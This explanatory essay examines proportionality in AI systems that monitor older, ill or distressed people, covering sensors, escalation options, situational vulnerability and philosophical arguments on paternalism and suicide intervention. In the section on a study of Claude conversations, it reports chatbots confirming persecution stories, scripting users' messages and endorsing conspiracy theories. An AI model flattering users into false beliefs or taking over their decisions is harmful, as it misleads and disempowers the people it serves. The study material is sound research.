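# Proportionality in AI assistance that monitors vulnerable users

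## How AI systems watch over people and what they can do with what they notice

A monitoring assistant is an AI system that observes a person, assesses risk, and can act on its assessment or alert someone. Families, care homes, public agencies and technology companies use such systems with people who are old, ill or in distress. The systems range from a front-door sensor with a rule about how long the door may stay shut to assistants that talk with someone all day and track their sleep, mood and medication.

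Proportionality means that an interference should burden a person no more than its benefit can justify. It matters in monitoring because living under observation is a burden even when nothing goes wrong, and because the possible responses range from a friendly question to a police officer at the door. Doing too little can also cause harm, since someone who falls alone at night may lie on the floor until a neighbour or relative happens to notice.

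### The main kinds of system

Care sensors are either worn or placed in a room. Kadem, Masri and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care*, reviewed 48 studies, of which 15 used wearables, 18 used room sensors and 15 used both. A smartwatch contains an accelerometer, which measures movement and can detect a fall or a change in gait, and usually an optical sensor that reads the pulse through the skin. Room sensors, also called ambient sensors, need no cooperation from the person being monitored. Infrared detectors register motion, pressure mats show whether someone is lying, sitting or walking, and acoustic sensors pick up sound. In a shared room, however, these sensors also pick up spouses, visitors and care workers.

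Location trackers mostly rely on a tag that the person carries. With radio-frequency identification (RFID), a nearby reader detects the tag, which shows where in a building the person is. Researchers have also put tags on household objects, which lets a system work out whether a person has eaten or taken out the rubbish.

Several recent projects in private homes use millimetre-wave radar, which works in the dark and through clothing, can detect breathing and heartbeat, and takes no pictures. AsiaOne's *Living alone, but not alone* (2026) describes a six-month pilot in Kuala Lumpur that combines radar with thermal sensors in up to 50 homes to detect falls and unusual inactivity. A Beijing neighbourhood is fitting palm-sized radar units to the ceilings of 26 households. According to Beijing Daily's *跌倒报警器“智能守护”独居老人* (2026), residents at a demonstration asked whether the device would record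 them around the clock, and staff answered that it captures neither sound nor images. But the same kit includes an alarm that responds to shouted cries for help, and that alarm must process sound even if it stores none.

Much cruder data can also be informative. In one district of Hefei, in eastern China, the local government has paid for door sensors and smoke detectors in the homes of over 600 older people who live alone. Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026) reports that community workers get an alert when a door has not moved for more than 24 hours. Other Chinese cities are trying smart water and electricity meters, whose readings suggest whether someone is out of bed and active.

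Cameras can record the most, but how much they reveal depends on their software. Some systems keep only a depth image, in which a person is an anonymous shape, and process it on the device. By contrast, another Hefei centre uses a camera-equipped robot that analyses an older person's facial expressions, eyes and small body movements and reports on their mental state.

ElliQ, a companion robot from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, combines monitoring with conversation. It looks like a small desk lamp next to a touch screen, has no face, and starts conversations unprompted. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026), which has two co-authors from the company, describes how ElliQ keeps track of medication and can notify a carer when the user feels unwell. Intuition Robotics intends it for people aged 60 and over who spend most of the day alone, excluding those with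 severe cognitive impairment. For *Forget Gen Z*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) spoke to an 88-year-old widower in New York State who has had one for about four years. He compared it to having somebody living with him, but said he sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while.

ElliQ's maker tells customers that the camera is a motion detector, apart from video calls and selfies. The camera's uses have since grown. Oitzman and Demaitre (2026), in *Negotiating independence*, report that ElliQ can now run balance and fall-risk tests by camera, follow shifts in sleep, mood and daily activity, and alert clinicians and relatives to a worrying change. It can also use ordinary talk, such as a chat about a trip to the market, to estimate how well someone manages everyday life, and a user could easily forget that these chats are being assessed. Berlinger and colleagues want users to be asked for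 permission before any health monitoring. They also want to keep companions distinct from surveillance devices, which gets harder with each function the company adds.

The company's legal terms also allow more data sharing than its stated principles do. In its code of ethics, the company promises to share data only with the user's "explicit and specific permission". Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025) allows the company to share personal information "with or without notice to you" in an emergency, or when it believes in good faith that this will help protect someone's safety. An emergency exception is easy enough to defend, but a user who had read only the code would not expect one.

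Chatbots differ from other monitoring systems because hardly anyone starts using one to be watched over. The model can respond to distress within the conversation, and separate software may scan the same conversation for danger. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how this works for ChatGPT. Automated tools flag worrying content or behaviour, and trained staff then read the flagged material in context. The company also looks for patterns across long conversations, since a message that seems harmless alone may look different alongside others. A chat log doesn't record the user's pulse or position in a room, but it may include things they have told nobody else.

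### Four stages, and how each can fail

Monitoring has four stages. The system observes, infers something about risk, and acts, and then a human responds. A case from Wuxi, China, shows all four. 林 and 乐 (2026) report in *AI打开养老新世界* that at 1:10 a.m. on 16 February, a radar device by an older woman's bed raised an alarm because she had left the bed. An operator saw on screen that nobody was near the device and phoned her three times without an answer. At 1:15 the operator called her family, who went to the home and rang back at 1:26 to say she had slipped in the living room and scraped herself. The operator called an ambulance at 1:29.

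The radar detected an empty bed, not a fall, and people worked out the rest by phoning. If she had been sitting in the kitchen with her phone in another room, her family would have gone across town for nothing on the same evidence.

Kadem and colleagues found that people with dementia forget wearables, take them off or resist them, so a fall detector may miss a fall because the person isn't wearing it.

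A system can also have all the data it needs and still draw the wrong conclusion. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 language models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, with the user's side written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. The models met between 20.2% and 93.3% of the clinicians' criteria for recognising a crisis, so the weakest often did not register one at all. Indirect signals are even harder to recognise, and *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (Axios, 2026) describes tests in which chatbots handled explicit suicide risk better than conversations that hinted at an eating disorder.

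A model can recognise a crisis and still fail to act usefully. Rein and colleagues found that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every recognition criterion, it then missed at least one step the clinicians had asked for, such as naming a particular crisis service. Most of those conversations still offered some route to human help, but about 18% of them offered none in the final reply.

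Finally, an alert does little good if nobody responds to it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* that care staff may switch off a technically capable system if its alerts disrupt their work. The Hefei scheme produces around a dozen alerts a day, or roughly one for every fifty homes, and somebody has to follow up each one. Responding is harder in private homes, where no staff are on site and the nearest relative may live hours away.

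### The intervention ladder

The possible responses form an intervention ladder, ranked by how far they intrude:

1. Do nothing. The system logs an event, or a reviewer dismisses it.
2. Ask. A watch taps the wrist, or a chatbot asks whether the user is safe.
3. Offer a helpline.
4. Suggest calling someone, and leave the call to the user.
5. Notify a person the user chose, such as a friend or a daughter.
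6. Notify someone the user did not choose, such as a care manager or a local official.
7. Call police or emergency services.

Escalation means moving to a stronger response, especially one that involves another person. The biggest step is probably from suggesting that the user make a call to having the system make it, because until then the user decides whether anyone else finds out.

OpenAI's responses to risks it detects in ChatGPT range from messages to the user to reports to the police. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) lists local helplines, encouragement to reach out to trusted people, and suggestions to take a break. It also describes an optional contact whom the company may alert after human review. OpenAI may also tell parents who have linked their account to a teenager's about signs of acute distress. The company notifies police of imminent and credible threats to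 others, but in an earlier statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, it said it was not then referring self-harm cases to police, out of respect for users' privacy.

Other systems skip intermediate steps or lack them. If an Apple Watch detects a hard fall and the wearer stays still for about a minute, it starts a 30-second countdown with taps and an increasingly loud alarm. If the wearer does not cancel, the watch calls emergency services and also contacts the wearer's emergency contacts. No human reviews the alert before the call. That is defensible for someone who may be unconscious, but it would be a disproportionate response to a sad message to a chatbot. The Beijing radar gives the person 150 seconds to get up before it calls and texts emergency contacts.

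ElliQ is one of the more cautious systems. Under Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Terms of Use* (2023), users cannot reach emergency services through it, but it can contact a chosen person. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* relays the chief executive's account of a user who kept saying she felt unwell. ElliQ asked whether it could tell her contact, she went to an emergency room, and doctors treated her for a urinary infection that had turned into sepsis. The story comes from the company, but it does show that a system can notify someone and still leave the decision with the user, provided the user is able to answer.

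The ranking holds only for typical cases. For example, a person with a broken hip will welcome an ambulance but might mind a text message to an estranged son.

Providers can also restrict or close an account, a response separate from those on the ladder. OpenAI bans users it finds planning violence and lets them appeal. Intuition Robotics can disable an account at once if the user creates "risk or legal exposure" for the company. This may protect other people or the provider, but it doesn't bring anyone to help the user, and it may take away something a person in distress relied on.

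### Working meanings

Arguments about these responses turn on a handful of words:

- Autonomy is a person's ability to run their own life by their own values, including in ways that others think unwise.
- Privacy is control over who learns what about oneself.
- Consent is agreement that a person gives freely, understanding what it covers.
- Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at the time when it arises. Someone may have it for one decision and lack it for another.
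- Paternalism is interfering with people for their own good. It is soft where the choice may not be informed, voluntary or competent, and hard where the choice is all three.
- Overreach is intervention or monitoring that costs the person more than its protective benefit can justify.
- Neglect is failure to take a protective step that was available and justified.

Preventing neglect and respecting a person's choices can conflict in ordinary situations. *Startup uses motion sensors and AI* (Schlosser, 2026) profiles a former Microsoft executive whose mother-in-law hurt herself in a fall and told no one. He later built a camera-free sensor system that tells families when a parent's routine changes. For someone in her position, such a system might prevent neglect, or it might override a decision to keep a fall private. That depends on why she kept quiet and whether she agreed to the sensors,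 neither of which a motion sensor can detect.

### Who pays and who controls

Someone other than the person being monitored often pays for the system. A district government funds the Hefei sensors, and a charity programme supplies the Beijing radar free. ElliQ costs from $40 a month plus a joining fee of $250, but public agencies in New York and several other states give it to older residents free. In 2026 Washington State's Medicaid programme, public health cover mainly for people on low incomes, also began to reimburse it.

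In Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ*, chief executive Dor Skuler explains that, to persuade payers, the company had to shift its case from the good ElliQ does for older adults to the return on investment it offers health plans. He argues that the two coincide, because an extra year at home is better for the person and cheaper for the state. That seems plausible for many users, but it is less clear for features that mainly supply a health plan with assessments.

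Relatives are the other big group of buyers. A third party can subscribe to ElliQ and name someone else as the user, and Intuition Robotics lends them the device. The company's sales page is written for the buyer, with questions about what "my loved one" will need. According to The Robot Report, relatives can use a carer's app to follow the older person's health and activity, set care goals for the robot to promote, and receive updates.

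Berlinger and colleagues recount that, while developing ElliQ, the team discussed "the AI's loyalty": whether a carer who has paid for the robot should have any claim on its data. The team decided to give the user control. ElliQ promotes a goal suggested by a relative only if the user agrees, although health professionals whom the user has connected can set some goals themselves, such as medication instructions. But a permission prompt does not ensure that an older parent can freely refuse a daughter who pays the bill and looks at the app every morning.

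Control also depends on who handles the equipment. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that staff read the alerts and dashboards in care homes, while families often set up and troubleshoot the equipment in private homes. The older person is the intended beneficiary but "not always the primary interface user". Default settings also affect control. Apple, for example, uses a different fall detection default for wearers who are 55 or older according to their birth date. Kadem and colleagues describe the resulting mix of interests in dementia care, where administrators want consistency and low cost, clinicians want measurable outcomes, carers want less work, and patients need autonomy and privacy. A chatbot's user may well be the paying customer, but the company still decides what counts as a sign of danger and which staff read the conversation.

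## Vulnerability as a group label or as a situation

A monitoring assistant needs a way to decide who gets extra protection. One way is to list groups, typically minors, older adults and people with a psychiatric diagnosis, and apply stricter safeguards to everyone in them. The other is to look for vulnerability situations, which are combinations of a person's condition, the content, the relationship and the setting that make harm more likely. A typical list would give extra protection to a healthy 80-year-old asking about train times but not to a 40-year-old whose marriage ended last night.

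Research ethics has long used lists of groups to identify vulnerable people. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which applies theories of vulnerability to driving, gives the example of the Belmont Report, a US commission's 1978 statement on protecting research participants, which treated vulnerability as a fixed attribute of groups. Regulators still take this approach. China's rules for companion chatbots, which took effect on 15 July 2026 (*New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, Science and Technology Daily, 2026), give heightened protection to minors and elderly users (*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, Latham & Watkins, 2026). A list is easy to administer and lets a provider act before anything has gone wrong.

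### Layers and sources of vulnerability

The main philosophical challenge to lists of vulnerable groups comes from the bioethicist Florencia Luna, who argued in 2009 for "layers, not labels". On her view, people are vulnerable to particular harms under particular conditions, and these layers can build up or fall away. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* relays her example of a woman who becomes vulnerable because she lives in a country that limits reproductive rights, not simply because she is a woman, and who is more vulnerable if she is also poor and illiterate.

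Later versions of the theory add triggers, which turn a latent layer into actual harm, and cascades, in which one layer sets off others. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* explains both. Suppose a man relies on his wife to sort his pills. This does him no harm until she goes into hospital (the trigger). He then misses doses and falls, and his fear of falling again keeps him indoors (the cascade).

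Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds distinguish three sources of vulnerability. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body and needing other people. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances such as poverty, bereavement or isolation. *Supporting the development of critical data literacies in higher education* points out that the third, pathogenic vulnerability, can come from the help itself. This matters most for monitoring, because a companion robot might ease someone's loneliness so well that they stop phoning their friends, and a fall alarm might make a family feel reassured enough to visit less.

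Group labels can also deprive people of something they would have wanted. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* examines the exclusion of psychiatric inpatients from genetic studies in low- and middle-income countries, and recommends that ethics committees use Luna's layers to assess each case. But a chatbot has only seconds to make an assessment that an ethics committee can make over weeks, and a motion sensor collects almost none of the relevant facts.

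### The case against uniform rules and group lists

In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to chatbots that talk as if they care about the user. They first reject uniform restriction, where a provider makes the chatbot refuse sensitive topics or drop its warm tone for everybody. This would remove benefits, since companion chatbots have eased suicidal thoughts among some students who had nobody else to talk to. It also doesn't address how the harm develops, which is usually gradually. A businesslike chatbot that is available without limit can foster the same dependence as an affectionate one. Finally, they expect users would move to less regulated systems, which is plausible, though they give no figures.

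They then make three objections to group lists:

- **Lists are never complete, and their categories overlap.** There is always a case for adding another group, such as carers, refugees or the recently bereaved, and one person may belong to several groups whose rules conflict.
- **Vulnerability changes.** Someone who is fine in January may be at risk in March, after a diagnosis or a divorce. The same person can also be hard to mislead about facts but easily hurt by an attachment.
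- **Labels do harm.** They stigmatise people and give others a reason to override what those people say they need. Meanwhile, an articulate user who fits no category gets the least protection.

Users learn which disclosures trigger restrictions. This is a serious practical problem for a monitoring assistant, which depends on people being candid.

Xu and colleagues write that "groups indicate where to look; situations determine what to do". In their view, group membership can raise the starting level of protection and give some safeguards more weight, but it should not determine the response by itself.

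### Five situations, and a user in several at once

They describe five recurring situations, which often overlap:

| Situation | What can go wrong | What Xu and colleagues want the system to do |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Comforting talk delays urgent help | In an emergency, interrupt and direct the user to help; in long-term illness, avoid crisis scripts |
| Emotional | A slightly wrong reply does outsized damage | Acknowledge before advising; don't mirror distress or reassure endlessly |
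| Cognitive | Agreement hardens a false belief | Put accuracy before agreement and invite the user to check |
| Autonomy | Decisions drift to the system, or someone is coercing the user | Keep alternatives visible; never treat agreement as authorisation |
| Relational | Attachment to the system crowds out people | Claim no special intimacy; notice growing attachment and step in gently |

Their hardest case for lists of vulnerable groups is a 78-year-old woman who lives alone, has congestive heart failure and is grieving for her spouse. Rules for older adults, the chronically ill and isolated people may all apply, and they may conflict. If the system picks the strictest rule, she could lose a source of company when she has the least. If it picks the first rule that matches, her protection depends on the order of the rules.

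Xu and colleagues use her only to criticise lists, but their five situations suggest how a system might treat her. When she asks for low-salt recipes, she needs practical help and no talk of emergencies. When she describes the first week without her spouse, the system should acknowledge the loss before it offers any advice. If over the following months she stops mentioning her sister and says that only the chatbot listens, it should steer her towards other people. If she writes one night that she has woken up unable to get her breath, it should put everything else aside and tell her plainly to call an ambulance. When situations overlap, the system should respond to the most urgent one first.

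The approach works less well if the system has only a motion sensor. Suppose it registers her walking around at three in the morning. Grief may be keeping her awake, or she may be unable to lie flat because her heart is failing. Grief calls for no alert, but heart failure could be an emergency. The sensible response is probably to ask her, which is near the bottom of the intervention ladder.

### Minors, and how a system knows who they are

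Xu and colleagues concede that age is the only usable signal for their main worry about minors, which is that thousands of ordinary conversations may teach a child what to expect from a relationship before the child can question it. This effect can't be detected in any single conversation. The same reasoning might extend to some adults with early dementia, whose difficulty in judging a confident answer may not show in what they type.

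A chatbot can't see how old its user is, so ChatGPT estimates age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when someone is active, and patterns of use over time. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a person talks about. If the model predicts that the user may be under 18, or if the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies teen protections, which include less exposure to depictions of self-harm and to violent or sexual role play.

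The system mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. In March 2026, The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said the system had classified roughly 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million underage users a week, that would leave around 12 million young people without the protections. Adults mistaken for teenagers can correct the error by giving a selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes users' annoyance at having to hand over more personal details because the system got their age wrong.

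So a group list can also require a lot of inference. It does have one advantage, which is that users can prove their age once, whereas they can't prove that they won't be in distress next month. OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account after the user verifies their age.

### What a study of real conversations found

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) came close to testing whether software can recognise situations at scale in *Who's in Charge?*. They sampled about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, leaving 110,233. A larger model then rated these from "none" to "severe" on several scales. On the vulnerability scale, "severe" meant that the user's capacity was badly compromised, for example by an acute crisis or an imminent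 threat to safety. No researcher read the raw conversations in the sample. Instead, models grouped similar conversations and summarised each group.

The study mainly examined "disempowerment potential", the risk that someone comes away from a conversation with false beliefs or hands over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. In the severe cases, the chatbot confirmed elaborate stories of persecution or scripted a user's messages to a partner word for word.

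About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, which would be roughly 300,000 a day at 100 million daily conversations. Severe potential for false beliefs was rarer, at 0.076% of conversations. But disempowerment potential became more common as vulnerability rose. Among conversations with that potential, signs of actual harm also became more common, such as a user acting on a conspiracy theory the chatbot had endorsed.

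Two findings favour the situational view. The most common kind of vulnerability was social, including isolation and relationship crises, and ordinary lists of vulnerable groups don't include people in a relationship crisis. Signs of actual harm were most strongly linked to attachment to the chatbot and to treating it as an authority. Both describe the user's relationship with the chatbot and could apply to someone of any age or diagnosis.

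These are correlations, and the same model rated both vulnerability and disempowerment from the same transcript, so some of the link may come from how that model interprets distress. Across 50 conversations, its ratings matched a human's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. That is accurate enough for a rough picture of a population, but much less reassuring for an individual, because a difference of one level could decide whether somebody phones the user's daughter. Two of the four authors are from Anthropic, and other chatbots may attract different users.

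User feedback won't reliably reveal the problem either. In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average.

### Does looking for situations mean more surveillance?

One objection to the situational approach is that a system must examine everyone to find the few who need help. In the Claude sample, software screened around 300 conversations for each one with severe vulnerability and analysed about 22 of those 300 closely, although it was also looking for other things.

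Martinez Pandiani, Streefkerk and colleagues (2026), in *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices*, call this kind of problem a "protection paradox". A journalist who wanted to support tighter regulation had asked the lead author to use face recognition and emotion detection to measure how often children appear in money-making family videos on YouTube. But to count the children, the software would have to find their faces, infer their moods and track them across videos, which would expose them again. Their case is about research, but an assistant that searches private messages for signs of despair raises the same problem.

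A chatbot that knows nothing about the user can also give less suitable advice. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), judges rated chatbots' advice with and without knowing details about the person asking. When they knew the details, the average score for health advice to moderately vulnerable users dropped from about five to about four on a seven-point scale.

Xu and colleagues respond by limiting what the system infers and how long it keeps the result. The system doesn't have to infer that someone has psychosis to avoid endorsing their belief that the neighbours are poisoning them. Its assessment should last only as long as the situation does, and it should not store a profile of the user. Users should be able to dispute the assessment, and the system should prefer responses that it can reverse.

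This seems a good answer for a chatbot that only adjusts its own reply. The model has to read the message anyway, and a gentler reply reveals nothing to anyone else. The answer is weaker for home sensors, where every extra measurement is a new intrusion, and it has three other problems.

Relational vulnerability is the clearest problem. Xu and colleagues write that the pattern is visible only across conversations, yet they also want no classification to persist. A system that discards each assessment can't detect that someone has slowly stopped mentioning their friends. It could store observations instead of classifications, such as how often a person talks through the night, but a few months of those would amount to a profile.

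Escalation is another difficulty, because an inference can't expire once the system has shared it with another person. If the system tells a daughter that her father sounds suicidal, she will remember the warning even after the system deletes the score.

Finally, if the system deletes its assessment of a user's situation without showing it to them, less data can leak, but the user can't get a mistake corrected. To make correction possible, the system would have to show the assessment when it makes it, or at least before doing anything the user would notice.

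Short-lived inference can therefore justify changing how a chatbot responds, but long-term tracking and alerts to other people need a separate justification. The proposal is also untested, and Xu and colleagues accept that current systems can't reliably do what it requires.

### How ageism enters monitoring in nursing homes

Replacing group labels with situations won't remove prejudice if the system's definition of a risky situation already contains it. Berridge and Grigorovich (2022), in *Algorithmic harms and digital ageism in the use of surveillance technologies*, make this argument about nursing homes in the United States and Canada. "Digital ageism" usually means age bias in technology, such as training data with too few older people. They think this definition is too narrow, because a system trained on more representative data could be more accurate and still restrict residents without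 good reason.

Deciding what counts as a risk involves assumptions about residents. A system might raise an alert when a resident stays in one place for longer than usual or approaches a virtual fence. Staff call walking about "wandering" when a resident has dementia, but some of these residents find it meaningful and enjoyable. Berridge and Grigorovich found little evidence that location tracking gives residents more freedom, although vendors and researchers often present it that way. They report that homes more often use it in addition to locked doors and other restraints.

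They describe a similar problem with software meant to predict aggression, which treats aggression as a symptom of dementia and looks for triggers in the individual. Overcrowding, boredom and short staffing can also cause aggression, but the sensors don't measure those. Staff are then likely to restrain or medicate the resident, which leaves those conditions unchanged.

Ageism also affects how people interpret a refusal. Berridge had earlier studied a sensor system in low-income apartments for older people who lived independently and did not have dementia. Social workers and relatives kept asking after residents had said no. Some gave residents an ultimatum, "it's this or a nursing home", and refusal could count as "irrational thinking". Despite a subsidy and this pressure, only 2% of the targeted residents accepted the system, and a fifth of those who had accepted it over the previous year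 had since stopped using it.

Refusing monitoring is harder in a nursing home, where the operator may install sensors in every room by default. Yet roughly 30% of residents in Canada and 50% in the US don't have dementia, so a rule that treats residents as unable to decide would be wrong about many of them.

Berridge and Grigorovich draw on existing research, with no new measurements, and say that nobody has a clear picture of how homes use these systems. Their examples still show what Xu and colleagues' right to dispute an assessment would require in practice. A resident who says she walks the corridor because she likes it should be able to get the alert changed, and staff should not record her objection as another symptom.

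## When overriding a person's choice for their own good is justified

The resident who likes walking the corridor should be heard, but listening to people doesn't commit anyone to doing what they ask. When a person refuses help or chooses something dangerous, somebody else sometimes has to decide whether to step in. Because a monitoring assistant can't physically restrain anyone, it overrides people by telling someone else about them or by continuing to watch after they have asked it to stop.

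### Mill's bridge

The usual starting point is an example from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to step onto a bridge that others know to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks an official or anyone else may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

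Mill holds that when harm is possible but not certain, only the person himself can judge whether the risk is worth taking, so others should warn him and then let him go ahead. He makes exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too excited or absorbed to think properly. Nearly everything a monitoring assistant detects is a possible harm rather than a certain one, so on Mill's view it should mostly warn, unless there is reason to think the person can't take in the warning.

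An official who stops a man from crossing an unsafe bridge is guessing that he doesn't know about the danger. The man might know and have his own reasons for crossing. Joel Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, which reprints an argument he first published in 1971, concludes that the official may still stop him, but only for long enough to find out. Feinberg calls a choice fully voluntary when the person knows the relevant facts, acts under no pressure or compulsion, and can think clearly. Most choices fall short of this to some degree. Because he is asking "whether the choice really is his", not whether it is wise, Feinberg would let the state prevent a person from harming himself only if the choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or if a temporary intervention is needed to establish whether it is.

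This is soft paternalism, which Feinberg called "weak" paternalism at the time. Hard paternalism would also justify stopping a man who understands the warning, is calm, and still wants to cross.

Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005), explains that in Feinberg's later work a choice must be more voluntary when the harm is larger or harder to reverse. If someone is tired and upset, their refusal of a shower might still be voluntary enough to respect, but a decision to die might not be. This standard seems right, but it gives whoever is intervening a lot of discretion. If they think the harm is grave enough, they can demand so much calm and information that no refusal ever counts as voluntary enough, which amounts to hard paternalism in practice. One safeguard is to settle beforehand what evidence would show that a choice is voluntary.

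Feinberg, writing about criminal law, rejected hard paternalism completely. Malm (2005) quotes his view that sovereignty over oneself is "an all or nothing concept", so it doesn't matter how large the harm is or how slight the coercion. Arneson calls this absolutism fanaticism. He compares a seat belt law with a theocracy that dictates nearly every important choice. Both are paternalistic, but the seat belt law barely limits people's control over their lives and may prevent their deaths.

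Arneson's view is more convincing for very light measures. A chatbot that shows a helpline number to a competent adult who doesn't want it has interfered for that person's own good, but it is hard to see much wrong with that. Stronger measures are harder to justify. Thaddeus Pope, a legal scholar who accepts hard paternalism under seven conditions, requires strong evidence, a significant harm and the absence of any morally preferable, less restrictive alternative. He also requires that the person has little interest in the freedom at stake, or that their strong interest in it is irrational. Most people have a strong and rational interest in not having a camera in the bathroom and in keeping what they confide in private from their relatives, so the justification for measures like these has to come from soft paternalism.

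### The argument for interrupting a suicidal crisis

The case for intervening against the will of a suicidal person is mainly a soft paternalist one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on suicide, calls it the "err on the side of life" approach. It rests on four premises:

1. Death is irreversible, whereas a mistaken interruption leaves the person alive to decide again.
2. Many suicidal crises pass.
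3. People in a crisis often choose with impaired judgement.
4. A brief interruption costs little compared with a life.

If all four hold, then someone who can't tell whether a person is choosing clearly should interrupt first and find out afterwards.

A critic can object that the irreversibility of death doesn't by itself justify overriding a person's choice to die. Competent adults make other irreversible decisions, such as refusing an operation they need to survive, and doctors accept them. The philosopher Richard Brandt, whom the entry quotes, described the choice as one between possible courses of a life, some shorter and some longer, and a longer one could be worse. Irreversibility still affects how sure others should be before they stand aside, because they canVcorrect a mistaken delay but not a mistaken death. This only justifies a short delay, since nobody can give a person back months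 of unwanted life.

There is decent evidence that suicidal crises pass. *Proximal Risk for Suicide*, the protocol for a study that surveys people several times a day, describes suicidal thoughts as shifting over hours and days and crises as typically brief. But they may come back. *Analyzing Trends in Suicidal Thoughts Among Patients With Psychosis in India* (2025) followed 14 patients for about 11 months on average. They reported suicidal thoughts 521 times in 3,253 surveys, with wide differences between patients and from month to month. For some of them, interrupting a crisis might have helped only until the next bad week.

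Fourteen patients with psychosis can't show how often crises recur in general, and a suicidal thought isn't a crisis. The objection that crises recur is still a serious one. The best answer is that an interruption only has to cover the acute episode. *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation* (2026) describes theories on which acute danger arises quickly in people with a lasting vulnerability, in some cases only hours or minutes before a suicidal act. Getting someone through that period is worth doing even if the vulnerability remains. The vulnerability itself calls for long-term help that the person wants, and repeated emergency interventions are a poor substitute for it.

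The premise about impaired judgement is the most contested. In its favour, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites studies in which over 90% of suicidal people had shown symptoms of depression before they died. Depression can make people misjudge probabilities and see only their present suffering. Many suicidal people act on impulse, and many are ambivalent and hope somebody will step in. But most people with depression never act on suicidal thoughts, and a diagnosis doesn't make anyone incapable of deciding. Someone who feels isolated may in fact be isolated. The reasoning also risks being circular if psychiatrists count suicidal behaviour as a symptom of a disordered mind, because they are then treating the choice as proof that the person was unable to make it.

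Feinberg's version of the argument isn't circular. He presumes that a wish to die is nonvoluntary until shown otherwise, which he thinks is possible in some cases. His argument therefore allows that some suicidal people are rational, but it requires a reasonable doubt about whether the wish is voluntary and a real opportunity to remove that doubt. Feinberg had in mind an official tribunal, with stricter procedures for stronger presumptions. A monitoring assistant has no comparable process. If it sends police because of a score and gives the person no chance to explain, it applies Feinberg's presumption without the opportunity for rebuttal that his argument requires.

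That leaves the claim that an interruption costs little. The philosopher Michael Cholbi attacks it in the Blog of the APA's *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (2025). He accepts for the sake of argument that paternalism can justify preventing a suicide, and then sets three conditions that he thinks many interventions fail:

- **Prediction.** The person must actually be likely to attempt suicide. Risk factors such as isolation, job loss and chronic pain are so common that most warnings are false, and one prominent researcher concluded that experts predict future suicidal thoughts about as well as a coin flip.
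- **Effectiveness.** The measure must work, and work better than one the person would agree to. Cholbi thinks the evidence favours measures people agree to.
- **Lifetime well-being.** The person's life must go better overall. Involuntary hospitalisation can cost someone their job and friendships, and leave them with trauma and stigma that are themselves linked to suicidal thoughts.

These are good objections to the view Cholbi attacks, which he calls the Paternalistic Presumption. It covers anyone who even has suicidal thoughts and puts the burden of proof on whoever would hold back from intervening. The objections are weaker against a narrower claim. Someone who writes that they are going to act tonight has given much better evidence than a list of risk factors could, and a few minutes of conversation can't do the harm that a week on a locked ward can.

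An interruption burdens a person more the higher it is on the intervention ladder. Pleading, asking questions and recommending help need little justification, according to the Stanford entry, because they work through the person's own reasoning. Coercive measures should be proportional to how serious the intention to die appears to be. The soft paternalist reason for holding someone no longer applies once the doubt about their state of mind has gone.

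### Three people

Suppose a man lost his job this afternoon, has been drinking since, and tells a chatbot that he will kill himself tonight. All four premises apply. His state of mind is new and may well pass, and Feinberg lists alcohol among the things that cloud judgement. Unlike Mill's official, the chatbot can talk to him, so it should try that first and encourage him to bring in someone he trusts. If he won't, or if he stops answering while the danger looks immediate, other people may be brought in against his wishes, even if he might be angry about it later.

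Suppose a woman has had suicidal thoughts on and off for twelve years but has no plan to act tonight. She has had a bad evening and wants to describe it to someone or something that won't panic. The argument for overriding her choice barely applies, because there is no act to interrupt, her judgement hasn't suddenly changed, and what she has chosen to do is talk. An alert to her sister would end the conversation she came for and teach her to leave out the important part next time.

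People familiar with someone's long history may stop listening, which is dangerous because acute crises can still arise quickly. It is sensible to ask this woman whether tonight is different from other nights, and to believe her answer unless something else contradicts it. In Kusterbeck's *Growing Ethical Concerns Surround AI Therapy Chatbots* (2025), the psychiatrist Juliet Edgcomb warns that the tension becomes acute when AI predicts suicide risk and triggers interventions that patients reject. Edgcomb is concerned that a patient's ability to decide can fluctuate, sometimes dramatically, which makes it tempting to attribute every refusal to a bad day. This woman's twelve years of experience are a reason to take her refusal seriously.

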